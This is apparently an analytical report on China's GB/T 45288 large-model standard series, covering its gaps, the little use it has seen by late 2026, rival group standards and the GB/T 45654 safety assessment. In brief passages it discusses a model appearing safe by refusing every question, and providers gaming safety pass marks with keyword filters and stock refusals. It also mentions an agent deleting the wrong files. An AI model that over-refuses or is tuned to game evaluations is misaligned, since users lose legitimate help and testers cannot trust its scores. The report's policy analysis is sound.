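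A more serious gap is the lack of any test for agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools. In the nearest task, the model breaks a job into steps and puts them in order, but doesn't have to carry them out. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Innovation Center, one of the main drafters, is leading work on a separate group standard for agents. The working group formed in January 2025, a month before Part 2 was issued, according to the drafting note for the agent standard (2025). The note attributes uneven products and low public trust to the lack of evaluation rules.

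Some of Part 2's gaps may be deliberate, because a standard that describes a method and leaves the data and thresholds to the tester goes out of date more slowly. A fixed test set attached in early 2025 would probably have leaked into training data by now, and a pass mark that was demanding then might be easy to reach today. The fire standards for building materials are split in a similar way, with the test method in one standard and the classes in another.

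This defence is convincing on difficulty. The mathematics clause lists arithmetic, equations, geometry and everyday word problems, which leading models in late 2026 rarely get wrong. But the list is explicitly open, so a tester can add research-level problems without waiting for a new edition.

Part 2's approach does not work for agents. Leading models can now finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and harder questions cannot test that ability. A laboratory would need a simulated workplace with files and tools, and a record of the model's actions, such as deleting something it should have kept. Part 2 has no method for this that a tester could fill in.

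Part 2 also lacks a definition of "capability item", a required margin of error and a check for leaked test items. These would not have gone out of date, so the risk of becoming outdated does not excuse leaving them out. Without them, a company testing its own model can choose easy questions, a lenient judge and a low pass mark, and still truthfully report that it followed Part 2.

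## Who has used the series, March 2025 to December 2026

Companies do not appear to have publicized any use of this freedom. A short web search in late 2026 found no certificate, grade or score from CESI or anyone else under any part of the series. The search did not cover CESI's own website, where such results would most likely appear, so some may well exist. But companies usually advertise good results, and when four models passed CESI's assessment in December 2023, both the state press and foreign outlets reported it. A large programme of assessments under the new standard would probably have led to some announcements or press coverage.

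Some results may also never become public, because Part 3 lets providers grade themselves and a provider that gives itself a low level has no reason to announce it.

Chinese laboratories issue certificates for large models. CTTL, a CAICT testing laboratory, gave a "Multi-modal LLM Capability Certificate" to Cangjie, a model from the car website Autohome, and describes the certificate as the start of an evaluation system for car-service platforms. The certificate is not evidence that anyone has tested Cangjie under Part 2 of the national standard, though a buyer could easily mistake it for a result under the standard because Part 2 also covers multimodal models.

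### Borrowed definitions

Other standards give clearer evidence of use. At least four documents from the second half of 2025 cite the series, mostly for its vocabulary.

The Internet Society of China's standard for government models, in force since August 2025, takes its definitions of "large model", "large-model service", "prompt" and "toolchain" from Parts 1 and 3. Its clauses on building, running and securing a model set their own requirements without referring to either part. The clause on evaluation calls for tools that support human and automatic scoring, comparisons between models, and test sets for general use and for government work. Part 2 covers these subjects but is missing from the standard's list of references.

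In August 2025, the China Computer Users Association and a Beijing industry alliance circulated a draft standard, *Software Development Cost Evaluation Platform: Capability Requirements* (2025). It covers software that estimates what other software should cost to develop. The draft cites Part 1 for its definitions of "large model" and "fine-tuning", and copies the odd note about logarithms. Parts 2 and 3 appear only in the bibliography. Asking for test results under Part 2 would have been natural, because a platform at the draft's highest level depends on a large model to read the project documents and has to estimate costs at least as accurately as human experts usually do.

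A Suzhou guide to recognising and grading AI companies (2025) cites Part 1 as essential to its clauses. The guide is meant to help officials measure the size of the industry and make industrial policy, so it has the closest connection to public money of any of these documents. If Suzhou tied subsidies to the grades, Part 1 would probably have a small influence on who received them, since it is one of several references, alongside standards on robot vocabulary and the exchange of knowledge graphs.

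Government tenders would be a more direct link. The cyberspace regulator's October 2025 guide lets each agency decide whether to write the series into its tenders, and it is unclear whether any has.

### A test method for banks

Banks in Sichuan and Chongqing have come closest to using Part 2. On 25 December 2025, three local financial associations issued the *Evaluation Guide for Large Language Model in Financial Applications* (2025), which lists Part 2 as its only essential reference. The drafters were nine banks, three local branches of the central bank, a university laboratory and a certification centre, so customers wrote most of the guide, whereas developers played a large part in writing the national series. The drafters complain in the introduction that the many models on the market vary widely in quality, and present the guide as a way to choose between them.

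The guide's main borrowing from Part 2 is the formula for accuracy. Testers use it for items such as extracting figures from a financial report, choosing the right software tool and answering factual questions. The rest of the method is largely the guide's own. It has 13 dimensions and 53 test items, and it defines a test item as the smallest unit of evaluation. Part 2 has no such definition for "capability item". The guide recommends five to ten rounds of testing, compared with Part 2's three runs, and calls for the same data set whenever a bank compares models.

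The guide also includes tests that Part 2 lacks. Testers send the model harmful requests, such as asking for help faking accounts to get a loan, and calculate the share it refuses. They also give it a set of financial tools and check whether it picks the right one and fills in the right parameters, though this is still far from testing an agent over a day's work.

The borrowed formula fits some of these items badly because accuracy includes true negatives, and it is unclear what those are when a model extracts company names from a text. Suppose a 1,000-word report contains ten one-word company names, and the model finds five of them and flags nothing else. Accuracy is (5 + 990)/1,000, or 99.5%, if every word counts, but 5/10, or 50%, if only the ten names count. The drafters probably mean the second, since they tell testers to compare the output with the labelled answers. F1, which Part 2's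 annex also provides, leaves out true negatives, so it is 67% either way.

The banks took from Part 2 a formula found in any introduction to machine learning, but not its tasks, its human rating scale or its rules for using a model as judge. This is still arguably a success, since the banks have filled in much of what Part 2 leaves open.

### What SAC says the series has achieved

On 26 June 2026, SAC said the series had unified the specifications for developing, evaluating and deploying large models, according to *More Than 40 National AI Standards Since 2025* (Securities Times, 2026). SAC listed the series among more than 40 national AI standards issued since the start of 2025, and said the new standards as a group had lowered research costs and made large-scale deployment easier.

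One set of national standards now covers all three stages, so the claim about the series is fair as a description of the documents. There is little evidence that it holds in practice. If the series had unified evaluation, different laboratories would probably have published results that a buyer could compare. The public evidence consists of a shared definition of "large model", a few other shared terms and one formula.

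SAC gave no figures on how many companies use the series or how much money it has saved them. It said that a different standard, which grades the intelligence of devices such as phones, helps to expose "fake smart" products and carry out industrial support policies, but it named no comparable use for the large-model series.

### Rival standards

The growing number of alternative standards also complicates the claim of unity. Two weeks after Parts 1 and 2 were issued, the Internet Society of China issued *Technical Requirements and Testing Methods for Large-Scale Pre-Trained Model* (2025), numbered T/ISC 0076-2025. It covers much of the same material as both parts in a single document. China Mobile, which co-leads the national task force, is listed first among the document's drafters, which also include CAICT, Baidu and Huawei. Its references do not include GB/T 45288.

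The two texts probably came from the same drafts. T/ISC 0076 defines a large model in almost the same words as Part 1, including the 100 million parameters and the logarithms. Its scale for human raters is also much the same and has the same gaps. Many of its technical requirements are as easy to meet as those of the standard for government models. For example, a large-model system must support at least one storage medium, which can be a hard disk.

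The main difference is that T/ISC 0076 names public test sets. They include MMLU, with 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and GSM8K, with about 8,500 primary-school mathematics problems. Two laboratories that use GSM8K can compare their scores, which Part 2 does not ensure. But these sets have been online for years, so leaked answers are a particular risk. T/ISC 0076 also measures how often deliberate attacks on a model succeed.

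T/ISC 0076 seems to have been finished in a hurry. Its definition of "fine-tuning" is a copy of the definition of "large model system", and it lists MATH, a set of competition problems, as having 125,000 problems instead of 12,500.

The China Electronics Standardization Association (CESA) has since added another method for testing language models. T/CESA 1436.1, included in CESA's list of 13 new group standards (November 2025), sets out dimensions, tasks, metrics and procedures. It is meant for testing bodies, an obvious audience for Part 2 as well. It could make Part 2 much more useful if it supplies the test sets and pass marks that Part 2 leaves open, but if it starts afresh, it gives laboratories another method to choose from. CESA's overview of 28 group standards (2026) includes a second standard for government models, months after the Internet Society's.

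Part 3, too, overlaps with another national standard, GB/T 45907-2025, which assesses the maturity of AI services in general. A provider of large models could presumably seek a grade under either, so a "maturity level" in a brochure means little unless the brochure also gives the standard's number.

In August 2026, MIIT approved a series of industry standards for large-model platforms. CAICT led the drafting of the standards, which cover data processing, training, inference, and the scheduling and maintenance of computing resources. Four of them took effect on 1 November. According to CAICT, China previously had no systematic standards for such platforms, and the new standards give buyers an authoritative basis for choosing one (*CAICT-Led Series of Industry Standards for Large-Model Platforms Released*, Yicai, 2026).

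This claim is bold, because it came more than a year and a half after Part 3, which devotes more pages to platforms than to either of the other two services. CAICT had a legal reason to make it, since under the Standardization Law ministries set industry standards for matters on which no recommended national standard exists. Part 3 grades a provider's service, while CAICT's standards set requirements for each kind of platform, so the claim is defensible if the new standards add technical detail that Part 3 lacks. Still, a buyer comparing platforms now has two sets of official criteria from two institutes of the same ministry.

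### A voluntary standard with a regulator behind it

The safety standard, GB/T 45654-2025, is also voluntary, but providers have much more reason to follow it. Under rules from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a safety assessment and register with the cyberspace regulator. In February 2024 the cybersecurity committee, TC260, published a technical document on how providers should assess themselves before applying, which later became the national standard GB/T 45654.

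The dates of GB/T 45654 suggest that the authorities expected companies to comply with it. SAMR and SAC issued it on 25 April 2025 and brought it into force on 1 November, so providers had six months to prepare, as they did for the mandatory labelling standard. More than half of the pages in GB/T 45654 are an annex on how to carry out a safety assessment.

Unlike Part 2, the 2024 document also set pass marks. Testers had to draw at least 1,000 questions at random from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5% of those that it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a model from appearing safe by refusing every question.

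A provider that fails the safety assessment may be unable to launch its model publicly, but ignoring GB/T 45288 has no consequence unless a customer asks for it. Providers therefore have a strong reason to reach the safety standard's pass marks, though not to exceed them. They can prepare for known types of question with keyword filters and stock refusals, which may raise the score more than they improve the model.

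Documents that cite GB/T 45288 also require registration. The Internet Society's standard for government models requires suppliers to offer a choice of registered models, and the cost-estimation draft requires a registered base model at its top two levels. Both use GB/T 45288 for vocabulary but rely on registration for some assurance about the model itself. Registration is easy to require because the regulator publishes lists of registered services, where a buyer can look up a model in minutes.

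A quality standard can cover much that registration does not. Registration doesn't measure how well a model translates or writes code, and a model that a power company uses only internally doesn't have to be registered. In such cases the customer has to decide what to test, and Part 2 at least provides a list of tasks to start from.

### The next parts, and agents

The status of the two planned parts, Part 4 on computer vision models and Part 5 on multimodal models, is unclear at the end of 2026. SAC's June 2026 statement mentions the series without listing its parts. Part 5 could add some of what Part 2 lacks, such as speech tests for text-and-audio models.

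The authorities have started with standards for connecting agents. SAMR announced seven such national standards on the day of SAC's statement, as Securities Times also reported. They cover overall architecture, identity codes, identity management, how agents describe themselves, how they find each other, how they interact and how they call tools. None covers the quality of an agent's work, so an agent could have a valid identity code and call a tool in the correct format, but still use it to delete the wrong files.

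Standards for connecting agents have an advantage over GB/T 45288 in attracting users. A company whose agents use a different format can't easily connect them to other companies' agents, so each company that adopts the standards gives others more reason to adopt them. A test can have the opposite effect, because a company with a weak model has more to lose by taking part as more of its rivals publish comparable scores.
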